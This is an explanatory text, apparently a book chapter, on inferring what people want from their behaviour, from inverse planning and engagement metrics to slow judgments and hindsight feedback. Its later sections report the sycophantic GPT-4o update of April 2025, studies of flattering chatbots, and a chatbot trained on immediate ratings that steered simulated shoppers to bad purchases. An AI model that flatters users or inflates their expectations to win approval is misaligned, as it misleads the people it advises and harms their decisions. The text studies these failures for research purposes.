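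The other source is false belief. The agent assigns probabilities to possible states of the world, such as a 90% chance that a noodle shop is open, and updates them by Bayes' rule when it sees the shop. An agent that knows its own tastes may still walk to a closed shop because it is wrong about the opening hours.

Planning ahead also requires guessing one's own later choices, and people do this differently. A naive agent assumes it will weigh its options later as it does now, while a sophisticated agent knows that it will discount future rewards anew at every step and plans around this.

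The two kinds of agent behave differently on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian cafe, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut store. Alice, who is naive, sets out for the cafe by the shortest route, but it passes one of the donut stores and she goes in. Her walk makes little sense if she wanted a donut all along, because the other branch was closer to her starting point. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route to the cafe that avoids the donut store. Her detour is evidence of how much she values the cafe, since she walked further to protect her plan.

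To work backwards from a walk to its explanation, the program considers a large number of possible agents. Each is a combination θ of utilities, beliefs, a discount rate k, a noise level α, and a type (naive, sophisticated or not discounting at all). Bayes' rule then gives

P(θ | actions) ∝ P(actions | θ) × P(θ)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The program calculates how likely each agent would be to take the observed walk, and multiplies this by how plausible that agent was beforehand. Evans and colleagues made all values within fixed ranges equally plausible at the start.

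The output is a set of competing explanations, each with a probability. If Alice knows the neighborhood, either her choices are very noisy or she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donut, since she headed for the cafe, but not so much more that she would have resisted the donut. If the noodle shop on Beth's way is closed, another possible explanation for her detour is that she wanted noodles and didn't know the shop was closed.

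In another case, an agent ate at the donut store on two trips out of three and took Beth's long route to the cafe on the third. The program estimated a 59% probability that the agent preferred the cafe. A version that didn't allow for time inconsistency inferred that the agent preferred donuts and attributed the detour to noise. The 59% estimate depended partly on the starting assumptions, and it rose when the researchers assigned a lower prior probability to very noisy behavior.

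Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with those of human subjects. In their first experiment, 120 people were told that the agent knew the area and were shown two earlier trips suggesting that the agent liked the cafe. They then rated explanations of Alice's walk or Beth's. The highest ratings went to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding it for Beth. In the second experiment, 31 people explained a version of Alice's walk in their own words and 40 explained a version of Beth's, without knowing what the agent liked or believed. The program and the subjects agreed on the three leading explanations for each walk. Both now favored false beliefs and plain preferences over temptation. Temptation fits the walks only if the utilities fall in a narrow range.

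In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips with two donuts, and 54% thought the agent preferred the cafe, with a margin of error of 7 points. This is close to the program's 59% but also compatible with an even split. The safest reading is that people do not simply count choices. None of the experiments could show that the program was right about anyone's preferences, because the agents were figures on a grid and the program was judged against onlookers' guesses. Evans and colleagues wanted a better standard and more realistic settings.

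### Long sessions and dissatisfied users

Online platforms can learn from far more behavior than three walks to lunch, but most of it resembles Ana's choices at the door. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a platform to the host of a party whose guest has eaten nearly all the potato chips. The host could reasonably refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping someone will move it out of reach.

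Their model splits a user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2", and treats only system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. The platform in the model aims only to improve its users' welfare, so any harm it does comes from misjudging what they want, not from pursuing advertising revenue.

The user looks at one item after another. An item is worth v to system 2 on average, and the time it takes would be worth W elsewhere. After each item, system 2 is still interested with probability q. With probability p, the item hooks system 1, and the user goes on to the next one regardless of system 2. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's "moreishness".

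A visit thus has two phases. The first lasts until system 2 has had enough, which takes 1/(1 - q) items on average, each with a net value of v - W. The second lasts as long as system 1 stays hooked, for an average of p/(1 - p) further items, each of which wastes W. Adding the phases together gives

expected utility = (v - W)/(1 - q) - pW/(1 - p)

expected session length = 1/(1 - q) + p/(1 - p)

System 2 anticipates all this and keeps the user away if the expected utility is negative. Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, and the platform gradually makes its content more moreish.

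| Moreishness (p) | Items per visit | Utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 0 |
| Higher | 0 | 0 (the user has quit) |

To the platform, everything seems to improve until the user abruptly goes "cold turkey". The platform could also have reached nine items per visit by keeping p at zero and making its content interesting for longer, with q at about 0.89. The user would then get a utility of 9 per visit instead of 1. Session length is the same in both cases, so the platform cannot use it to tell which one it has achieved.

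Moreishness can also be harmless or even useful. People are glad to have seen some of the content that grabs them, like a science video with good jokes. If v rises along with p, so that v = 2 + p, utility climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as p approaches 0.55. It then declines, reaching zero at about 0.90, where sessions are longest. Maximizing engagement would therefore raise utility at first and then lower it. Kleinberg and colleagues conclude that a platform has to find out which of its content resembles chips and which resembles salad, and that features such as autoplay will do more harm with the chip-like content.

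The model leaves out addiction in the full sense, in which past use changes how much a person needs later. The platform in the model also observes only session length, although real platforms record much more.

### Reading value from return visits

In that model, the platform learns that its content was too moreish only after the user has left. Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues at Meta (2024), in *System-2 Recommenders*, proposed looking for earlier signs in how soon people come back. They assume that a gripping but worthless session makes a person likely to return soon, but that this effect fades faster than the effect of a useful session.

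They express this with a Hawkes process, a type of model that seismologists also use because one earthquake makes others more likely. A person's rate of visits at time t is a constant baseline plus a contribution from every earlier visit. A visit at time s contributes

a₁b₁ exp(-b₁(t - s)) + a₂b₂ exp(-b₂(t - s))

Here a₁ depends on how moreish the content of that visit was for this person, and a₂ on how useful it was. The two effects fade at rates b₁ and b₂, and b₁ is larger.

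For example, suppose that Ana spends one session on celebrity gossip, with a₁ = 0.4 and a₂ = 0.1, and another on a guide to pruning fruit trees, with a₁ = 0.1 and a₂ = 0.4. Suppose also that time is measured in days and the decay rates are 4 and 1, the values Agarwal and colleagues use in their simulations. Immediately after the gossip, Ana's rate of return is higher by 1.7 visits a day, compared with 0.8 after the guide. One day later, the gossip adds only 0.07 visits a day and the guide adds 0.15. Over the long run, each session directly triggers half a visit on average (a₁ + a₂ = 0.5), so a platform would need to look at the timing of return visits, not just their number, to tell the two sessions apart.

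Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, only one set of values for moreishness, usefulness and decay fits the pattern of visits, and that the standard estimation method finds it given enough data. The platform can then rank items by usefulness alone. In simulations with a thousand items, the method recovered the hidden values, and its recommendations gave users much more utility than recommendations chosen to maximize engagement.

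These simulations used artificial data generated from the model itself, so they show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, which is doubtful. The proof also requires that a session's content not depend on when the person visited before, but real recommender systems constantly react to recent activity. A more basic difficulty is that the mathematics only separates an effect that fades quickly from one that fades slowly. Calling the slow one "utility" is an assumption, since a lasting compulsion would fit the mathematics as well as a lasting benefit. For example, a gambler who comes back every Friday for years would look like one of the platform's most satisfied users. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they do not model long-term addiction.

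### What Twitter users said they wanted

Another way to find out whether engagement matches what people want is to ask them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 Twitter users in February 2023 in a preregistered study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm would have shown each participant, and the researchers retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets, mixed together in random order. Because each person rated both sets, the study compares two selections of tweets rather than groups of people who used different feeds.

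For every tweet, participants said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall, they rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower. Twitter's internal experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with the algorithm than without it, so at least for politics, the selection that kept people on the site longer was not the one they said they wanted.

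The tweets selected by the algorithm were more partisan than the chronological ones and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 standard deviations. Their authors expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations across all tweets and 0.75 across political tweets. Readers also felt somewhat worse about their political opponents after reading the algorithm's selection. Participants had chosen to follow the accounts that produced the chronological tweets, so those choices alone don't explain the differences.

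Milli and colleagues then built a third feed, which was not in the registered plan. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that person most wanted to see. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but mostly because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards opponents stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties between tweets in favor of those without hostility towards opponents, they greatly reduced it without giving people more tweets from their own side.

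The result complicates the simple view that engagement reveals impulses and surveys reveal reflection. Amanda Agan and colleagues had found the opposite pattern on Facebook for groups defined by race or religion. Ranking by engagement increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that a preference for one's own political side may be partly deliberate. Participants may also answer survey questions fairly hastily when rating the eleventh tweet in a row. Their answers record what they say they want at that moment, and someone who rejects an opponent's argument in two seconds might on reflection want to hear more from that side.

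The study has other limits. The third feed drew on only about twenty tweets per person, half of which the engagement algorithm had picked. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general. The study also covers only one moment, so it doesn't show whether the effects last. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram that ran for up to three months found no significant effect of ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps. Still, the study is good evidence that even large amounts of engagement data can mislead a platform about a particular kind of content, and that asking users a few direct questions can reveal the mistake.

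### Why behavior alone cannot settle the matter

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that no amount of observed behavior is enough by itself to infer a person's preferences. The direct questions may therefore still be needed, even with more data and a better model of human psychology.

They describe a person by a reward function, which lists what she values, and a planner, which turns those values into actions. The planner contains all her rationality and all her biases. Suppose a program already knows exactly what Ana would do in every situation, so that further observation would teach it nothing. It still has to divide her behavior into a reward function R and a planner p. Any pair for which p(R) equals her actual behavior is compatible with the evidence, and there are far too many such pairs. Three of them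 are absurd:

- Ana values nothing. Her reward is zero whatever happens, and her planner produces her usual behavior regardless of reward.
- Ana values exactly what she does. Every action she takes earns a reward of 1 and every other action earns 0, and her planner takes whatever pays most at once. She is right to eat the donut at the door and equally right to order the salad in advance.
- Ana hates everything she does. Every action she takes earns -1 and every other action earns 0, and her planner unfailingly picks the worst one.

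A fourth pair reverses a sensible one, in which Ana values the salad at 6 and the donut at 0 and discounts hyperbolically. The reversed pair changes the sign of every reward and gives her a planner that minimizes discounted value instead of maximizing it. Both pairs predict the same lunches, with the same lapses at the door, but an assistant that accepted the reversed pair would try to keep Ana away from salads.

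Scientists usually prefer the simplest theory that fits the data. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Running a compatible pair's planner on its reward function reproduces all of Ana's behavior, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the behavior itself. Each absurd pair consists of that behavior plus a line or two of code, so it is about as simple as a pair can be. The reversed pair adds little more than two minus signs to the sensible one.

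A sensible pair probably needs a longer description than the absurd ones, because it has to specify how strong each bias is and when it operates. In one experiment, an irrelevant number had more influence on what people would pay for chocolate than on what they would pay for wine, and a full account of Ana's biases would have to include such details. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the sensible pair needs a longer description but do not prove it, and their measure depends on a reasonable choice of programming language. Their point about the reversed pair, that simplicity gives no reason to prefer what Ana wants to its exact opposite, holds even without that claim.

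A later forum post, *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, compares the problem with two physical theories that make identical predictions. No data can distinguish the theories, and a physicist can use either one to make predictions. With preferences, the choice matters a great deal, because an assistant could use either pair to predict Ana's lunch but would have to choose between them to order it for her.

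### Assumptions and evidence that narrow the choice

People nevertheless judge one another's wishes and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some beliefs about what is worth wanting and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could derive these beliefs from observation alone. They call these beliefs "normative assumptions", and a program needs some of them too.

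Every method in this section relies on at least one assumption about which behavior reflects a person's preferences. Evans and colleagues rule out the reversed Ana by assuming that agents tend to choose what they value. They also treat steep discounting as interfering with a person's preferences, not as a preference for having pleasure early. Kleinberg and colleagues define a person's true preferences as those of system 2. Agarwal and colleagues treat the effect that fades slowly as the valuable one.

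These assumptions are reasonable, but some are much safer than others. Hardly anyone will dispute that Ana is not trying to be miserable, so no designer will adopt the theory that she hates everything she does. It is harder to say whether a donut at the door is a lapse or a treat she fully endorses, and people who know her well might disagree. Her craving may be a legitimate reason that counts for more at the door. The impossibility result is a practical danger in such cases, because a designer could easily build in the wrong view of her donuts, and observing more of her lunches would never correct it.

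One response is to weaken the assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a promising attempt in which the planner starts out as noisily rational and then adapts to fit a systematically irrational person. This approach starts from the assumption that people are roughly sensible and uses data to learn how they depart from it.

Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a very strong hand who calls her opponent's confident bets. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with her opponent, take his confidence to mean that he has the better hand, and want him to win. The two motives are opposites here, but they produce the same action. If she were a computer program, one could read her code to see whether she had estimated her chances from the cards or from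 his behavior. But this works only if the variables in the code mean what their names suggest, and a human brain has no named variables. One could also watch her in other games, where the motives would lead to different actions, but interpreting those games requires normative assumptions as well.

The most accessible extra evidence is what people say about their own choices, though it is not decisive. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values shift with trivial details like the order of the questions, and that some of Slovic and Tversky's subjects changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. If Ana partly constructs her preferences when someone asks, there may be no fixed reward function to recover. Even so, her opinion of yesterday's donut can help distinguish between explanations that fit her lunches equally well.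 To use that opinion, a program must assume that she judges better the next day than at the door. Ana can consider and reject this assumption for herself, unlike one about the shape of a discount curve.

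## Learning from slow judgments and hindsight

Ana's opinion of yesterday's donut is useful because she has had time to think since she stood at the door, and she knows how the donut made her feel. Researchers have tried to get these advantages into AI training data by giving people longer to think before they answer, or by asking them after they have seen the consequences. Both methods should improve the labels (the human verdicts that a model learns to predict), but they also make labels slower and more expensive to collect.

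### Many fast judgments and a few slow ones

In *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018) looked for a cheaper way to learn from careful thought. They call a judgment fast if it takes about 30 seconds or less. A slow judgment may involve long reasoning, research and discussion. For example, a student can tell immediately whether a video lecture is audible, but finding its factual errors might take five hours. A platform can collect millions of fast judgments but could not pay for millions of five-hour reviews.

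The idea was to collect many fast judgments and only a few slow ones. On very easy or very hard questions, extra time changes little, so the fast answer is nearly as informative as the slow one. A model that learned to recognize such questions could train mostly on fast judgments. *Predicting Slow Judgments*, a project page by Ought, the research organization that worked with the Oxford team, describes the fast answers as noisy labels. It also notes that the approach resembles the distillation step in amplification, where a fast model learns to give answers that took people much longer.

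Existing datasets did not contain fast and slow answers by the same person to the same question, so the team collected their own, using two tasks. In the Fermi task, named after the physicist's back-of-the-envelope estimates, people judged whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms, without looking anything up. They had 15 seconds for a fast answer, another 60 seconds to revise it, and then another 180. In the Politifact task, they judged whether a statement by an American politician or journalist was true, and they could search the web. The three stages lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds. At each stage of both tasks, people gave a probability between 0 and 1, aiming to get as close as possible to the right answer, which for Politifact was the verdict of professional fact-checkers.

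The Fermi data contain 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions. The Politifact data contain 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements. Most participants were volunteers, because the team found no way to pay people that encouraged honest effort without also encouraging them to look up the Fermi answers. The median participant answered only five questions in each task.

The models had to predict a given person's slow answer to a given question. If h(q, u) is the slow answer of person u to question q, and ĥ(q, u) is the prediction, the loss function is the mean squared error:

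loss = average of [h(q, u) - ĥ(q, u)]²

If Ana's slow answer is 0.9 and the model predicts 0.7, the squared error is 0.04. The target is Ana's conclusion, even if she is wrong about the whale.

Every participant went through all three stages, so the team had many slow answers. To simulate a small budget, they hid most of these from the models during training. Under "heavy" masking, 90% of the question-person pairs kept only the fast answer, 7% kept the fast and medium answers, and 3% kept all three. If everyone used all the time allowed, answering a hundred Fermi questions at all three stages would take about seven hours, compared with 44 minutes for the masked mixture.

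### What the models could predict

These are the errors of four methods and two hypothetical models that already know the truth. Lower is better.

| | Fermi, no masking | Fermi, heavy masking | Politifact, no masking | Politifact, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Collaborative filtering (SVD) | 0.102 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.127 |
| Regression on all answers to the question | 0.098 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.127 |
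| Neural collaborative filtering | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.129 |
| Predict the correct answer with certainty | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Predict people's average answer, given the truth | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

Collaborative filtering predicts, for example, someone's rating of a film from the ratings of people with similar tastes. With heavy masking, it achieved the lowest error on Fermi, 0.112, compared with 0.138 for a model that always guesses 50%. On Politifact, the lowest error was 0.127, compared with 0.137. These improvements are small for the amount of work involved. Measured by the square root of the error, the typical miss fell from about 37 percentage points to 33 on Fermi, and from 37 to 36 on Politifact.

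More encouragingly, the models' performance fell little when most of the slow answers were removed. On Fermi, the best method beat the 50% guess by 0.040 with all the slow answers and by 0.026 with 3% of them, so it kept about two thirds of its advantage but required roughly a tenth of the people's time. This does not show that the fast answers were responsible, because the published results don't include the same models trained on the few slow answers alone.

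The test was also harder than the original idea suggests. Before the masking, the team removed the medium answer corresponding to each answer in the test set, and in 80% of cases the fast answer too. In those cases, the models had to predict Ana's slow answer without her fast one, using other people's answers and her answers to other questions.

The last two rows of the table show predictions of people's judgments based on the correct answers. Predicting the correct answer with full confidence was much worse than always guessing 50%, because people are often unsure or mistaken. Predicting the average probability that people assign to true statements when a statement was true, and to false statements when it was false, worked well. On Politifact, it beat every method that had to learn from the data. A model with more knowledge of the world could therefore have done better, if it could also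 predict how people respond to the truth.

### Faults in the data

Evans and colleagues acknowledged that their dataset was probably not a good test. Slow answers were more accurate than fast ones on average, but by less than the team had hoped. People often began near 50% and grew more confident with time, while confident first answers seldom changed. A task that needed more research would have separated fast and slow judgments better, as long as the extra work improved answers enough for people to keep going.

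The differences between participants were also hard to tell from noise. The team ranked participants by their accuracy on half of their answers, then checked the ranking against the other half. They could not rule out that the top two thirds were equally accurate. Collaborative filtering depends on finding people who resemble one another, and the typical participant's five answers were far too few for that.

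The models also could not make much use of the questions themselves. Some questions were clearly harder than others, but recognizing a hard question takes knowledge of language and the world, and each task had fewer than 2,500 questions to learn this from. The regression in the table ignored both the wording of the question and the identity of the person, yet it was one of the two best methods.

Even a perfect dataset of this kind would only partly substitute for one about preferences. A factual question has the same right answer for everyone, so people's answers differ mainly because of their knowledge and skill. But if Ana and her neighbor each spend a week thinking about moving to a small town, they may reach opposite conclusions without either being wrong, and a preference model has to learn those differences. There is also no answer key to prove that the week's thought improved Ana's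 judgment. Factual questions are a better substitute when a preference depends on facts, such as whether any firm in the town would hire her. Evans and colleagues tried a more personal task, asking researchers how useful various machine-learning papers were for their own work, but they did not get enough volunteers.

The team tried the language models of 2018 but struggled to train them on so little data without overfitting, which means learning the peculiarities of the training examples. Current models already contain a great deal of knowledge, so nobody has to collect millions of questions to teach them which ones are hard. This knowledge should help most with the facts that slow judgments depend on. But it doesn't include what Ana in particular would conclude, and a knowledgeable model might predict the right answer instead of hers, which is the mistake in the table's fifth row.

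Developers can also tell a language model in words how good a label is. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) attach to each training example a description of how faithfully the feedback reflects what the developers wanted. When the model is deployed, the developers instruct it to act as though a high-fidelity monitor were assessing it. The flawed feedback in their tests rewarded bias in one setting and agreement with the user in another. Developers could describe thinking time the same way, marking most labels as "thirty seconds" and a few as "five hours", and then ask for the five-hour judgment. They would still need to compare the model's answers with those of people who had spent the five hours, to check whether it had learned to predict the results of longer thought or just to sound more serious.

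### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

More time to think helps only with things a person can work out or look up, so it won't help Ana know how a piece of advice will turn out. But developers often collect judgments that people make within seconds and before they have acted on the answer.

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, that turned out to be sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

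On May 2, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. This signal is often useful because users tend to give a thumbs-down when something has gone wrong, but it can also favor agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to the model's use of memory, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. OpenAI described no experiment that isolated the effect of the buttons.

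Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices in side-by-side comparisons and how much they used it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process, and it released the model because the users had responded well. The trial relied on much the same kind of quick approval as the new training signal, so it was poorly suited to detecting a model that had become too good at winning approval.

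OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let doubts about a model's behavior block a release even when its metrics were good. It also said it would give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is a better signal than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it is not the same as a considered preference, because someone might be satisfied for years with an assistant that always takes their side.

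### How people rate flattery

Later experiments suggest that the April update exploited a common tendency. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first compared 11 AI models with people who gave advice online. The models endorsed what users had done 49% more often than the people did. When a Reddit community had judged the writer of a post to be in the wrong, the models still took the writer's side 51% of the time.

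Cheng and colleagues then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants each talked with a chatbot for eight turns about a real conflict from their own lives. Those who got the sycophantic chatbot felt about 25% more in the right than the others and were about 10% less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic replies as higher in quality, trusted the model more, and were more inclined to use it again.

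People also choose flattery when alternatives are available. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 participants talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, then picked the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic one was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants discussed their opinions with several kinds of assistant and rated an objective one 3.66 out of 5 for respect and a strongly sycophantic one 4.47. The unmodified assistant also scored higher than the objective one and did not differ significantly from the sycophantic ones.

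All these ratings came soon after a conversation, so they are weak evidence of what people would think a month later, once they know whether a friend has forgiven them. Some might stand by their choice, because wanting to feel understood is a good reason to prefer a conversation, and people can sensibly choose one assistant for company and a blunter one for advice. But a developer who trains on immediate ratings cannot distinguish these people from those who would regret their choice.

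### Rating advice after seeing the consequences

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that immediate ratings fail because they depend on an implicit prediction. Someone who has just received shopping advice cannot yet know whether it was good, so she has to guess how the purchase will work out, and the assistant she is rating has just influenced that guess. Training on such ratings therefore rewards the assistant for raising her expectations.

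The paper's remedy is hindsight feedback, using a method called reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS). The outcomes are simulated because no company can have thousands of people buy televisions and live with them before each round of training. A language model simulates what the user would probably do after the conversation and what would result. The evaluator sees the conversation and the simulated outcome before judging which of two assistants was better. The developers then train on these comparisons as in ordinary RLHF.

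The change is easiest to see in the quantity that each method estimates. If U is how well things turn out for the user, then

foresight value = E[U], using the user's beliefs after the conversation

hindsight value = E[U], using a simulator's beliefs, formed without the conversation

The advice still affects the hindsight value by influencing what the user buys, but it no longer affects how good the purchase is expected to be.

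Suppose Ana needs a television with 8K resolution. A cheap set with 8K would be worth 1 to her, a more expensive set that certainly has it is worth 0.7, and a set without it is worth -1. The cheap set has a 30% chance of having 8K. An honest assistant tells her so, and she buys the expensive one, expecting 0.7. A flattering assistant assures her that the cheap set will be perfect, so she becomes 95% sure that it has 8K, buys it, and expects 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (-1) = 0.90. If she rates the assistants at this point, she rates the flattering one higher. In the simulation, the cheap set has 8K in only 30% of cases, so buying it is worth 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × (-1) = -0.4 on average, and the honest assistant gets the higher rating.

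Liang and colleagues tested the method with chatbots that advised on shopping, restaurants and online courses. Each simulated customer had a requirement, such as 8K resolution. The chatbot could see the features of three products, but the customer could not. A purchase that failed the requirement scored -1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored up to 1, depending on whether a cheaper product would also have met the requirement. The team generated 11,000 comparisons for each type of advice.

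In shopping, simulated customers rated the chatbot trained on immediate feedback highly but made poor purchases with its help. On a scale from -1 to 1, their ratings averaged 0.97, while their purchases scored -0.71. With hindsight training, the ratings averaged 0.41 and the purchases 0.18. In one transcript, a customer wanted the cheapest 8K television. The sets at $1,860 and $1,438 had 8K, and the resolution of the $1,010 set was unspecified. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback correctly named the two 8K sets but then recommended the $1,010 set as the cheapest with 8K. The chatbot trained with hindsight recommended the $1,438 set.

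They then recruited 200 people across ten shopping scenarios. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback and half used one trained with hindsight. Participants received a requirement, asked the chatbot about features and prices, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement. Everyone rated the chatbot again, and buyers could keep or return the product, which measured regret.

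| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision (-1 to 1) | -0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people could hardly tell the two chatbots apart and slightly preferred the worse one. A company that relied on these first ratings would have had no reason to switch to the better one.

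This is strong evidence that the hindsight-trained chatbot gave better advice in this setting, but weaker evidence about learning from people, because a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, supplied all the training comparisons. To check it, Liang and colleagues asked 30 people about each of ten scenarios, and the model agreed with the majority every time. But with only ten scenarios, a model that agrees with the majority three times out of four would still have about a 6% chance of matching it on all ten.

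The experiment also left out the hardest part of the problem, because participants were told what to want. Hindsight only had to correct a false belief about a product, and it did so within minutes. Ana has no list of features to check when she judges advice about her conflict with a friend. Seeing what happened afterwards would help, but she might still need to think about how much the friendship matters to her.

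### When the simulated future is wrong

Simulators make mistakes, but Liang and colleagues answer that these mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort the user's expectations. They are right about deception, but a mistaken simulator can still train a chatbot to give honest but bad advice. In Ana's case, buying the cheap set looks better than buying the expensive one whenever the simulator puts the cheap set's chance of having 8K above 85%. The true chance is 30%, so an estimate of 60% would be wrong but harmless here, while an estimate of 90% would train every chatbot to recommend the wrong television.

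To test this, Liang and colleagues replaced the large simulator with the much smaller model they were training as the chatbot. The average value of purchases fell from 0.18 to 0.12, still far above the -0.71 from immediate feedback. So the method works even with a weaker simulator. They did not test a simulator that was consistently wrong in a particular direction, which is the more dangerous case. The argument about incentives also holds only if the simulator has no access to the conversation when it generates the product's details. Otherwise it might treat the chatbot's claims as facts.

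Developers also need to be careful about how they train the simulator. *Bradley-Terry Training Can Distort Outcome Probabilities of Initially Accurate Language World Models* (2026) describes a language model that estimated the possible outcomes of a robot's push. At first, its estimates of the danger were off by only 2.4 percentage points. After further training on comparisons from a truthful judge, the model had moved between 33 and 43 percentage points of probability onto outcomes that never occur, and the robot held back from safe pushes. Shopping advice is a very different task, but the result suggests that a model trained to win comparisons may be a poor choice for predicting consequences.

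Simulating distant consequences is also difficult. Liang and colleagues prove that if later rewards count for less and are bounded, the error from stopping a simulation early shrinks exponentially with the simulation's length. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, stopping after ten steps leaves out at most 31% of the possible range of value, and stopping after fifty leaves out less than 0.5%. The proof doesn't establish whether the fiftieth step is simulated accurately. This hardly matters when someone is buying a television, but when they are deciding whether to move to another town, most of the important consequences come in the steps a simulator is least able to predict. Liang and colleagues accept that complex, drawn-out situations will need a more adaptive method.

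A developer could instead use what really happened. *Future-as-Label* (2026) does this for forecasting. It trains a model on events whose outcomes are already known, hides everything that came out after the prediction date, and scores the model's predictions against the outcomes. The outcomes give the model information that a judge could not supply by rereading the question. But this requires someone to have recorded the outcome, and the record won't include how much Ana minded. Ana also sees only what follows from the option she chose, while a simulator can show her what follows from both. Finally, good advice can turn out badly through bad luck, so a developer needs many cases, real or simulated, for the luck to average out.

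### Asking viewers whether it was worth their time

Recommender systems face a real version of the shortage that the 2018 team simulated by hiding slow answers. They have many clicks and very few considered answers. A platform can ask a small share of its viewers "Was this worth your time?" and train a model to predict the answer from their behavior and the content. It can then rank videos by the predicted answer, even for people it has never asked. People answer the question after watching, so their answers have some of the advantages of hindsight. But they usually answer in a second or two, and they may not yet know whether a video about back pain has helped.

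Surveys are especially useful for learning about people who leave little other data. *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025) describes POPROX, a platform where researchers test news recommenders on volunteers over long periods. Some readers rarely click, and surveys give researchers another way to find out whether those readers are satisfied. The questions can also cover slower effects, such as whether the system helps people understand the news or develop their interests. The platform uses a single question for each topic to avoid tiring its unpaid volunteers.

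Many people ignore surveys, and those who answer may differ from those who don't. *USM* (2024) deals with this in a system that asks viewers whether they were satisfied with a video and whether it was sexual or inappropriate. The system predicts both what people will answer and how likely each person is to answer. It then gives more weight to answers from people who were unlikely to respond, a method called inverse propensity weighting.

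Suppose a platform surveys 1,000 regular viewers and 1,000 occasional ones about a video. Of the regulars, 20% answer, and 160 of those 200 liked it. Of the occasional viewers, 5% answer, and 20 of those 50 liked it. Overall, 180 of the 250 respondents liked the video, or 72%. Weighting each regular's answer by 1/0.20 = 5 and each occasional viewer's by 1/0.05 = 20 gives (160 × 5 + 20 × 20) / 2,000, or 60%. If the people who answered are typical of their groups, 60% is the right estimate for all 2,000 viewers.

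They may not be. Suppose 40% of the occasional viewers liked the video, but those who did were more likely to answer, so 32 of the 50 answers were positive. The weighted estimate would then be 72%, although the true figure is still 60%. Weighting corrects only for differences that the platform can observe, like how often someone visits, so it cannot correct for people closing the survey out of annoyance unless the platform has some other sign of their annoyance. Viewers who have already quit will not answer at all.

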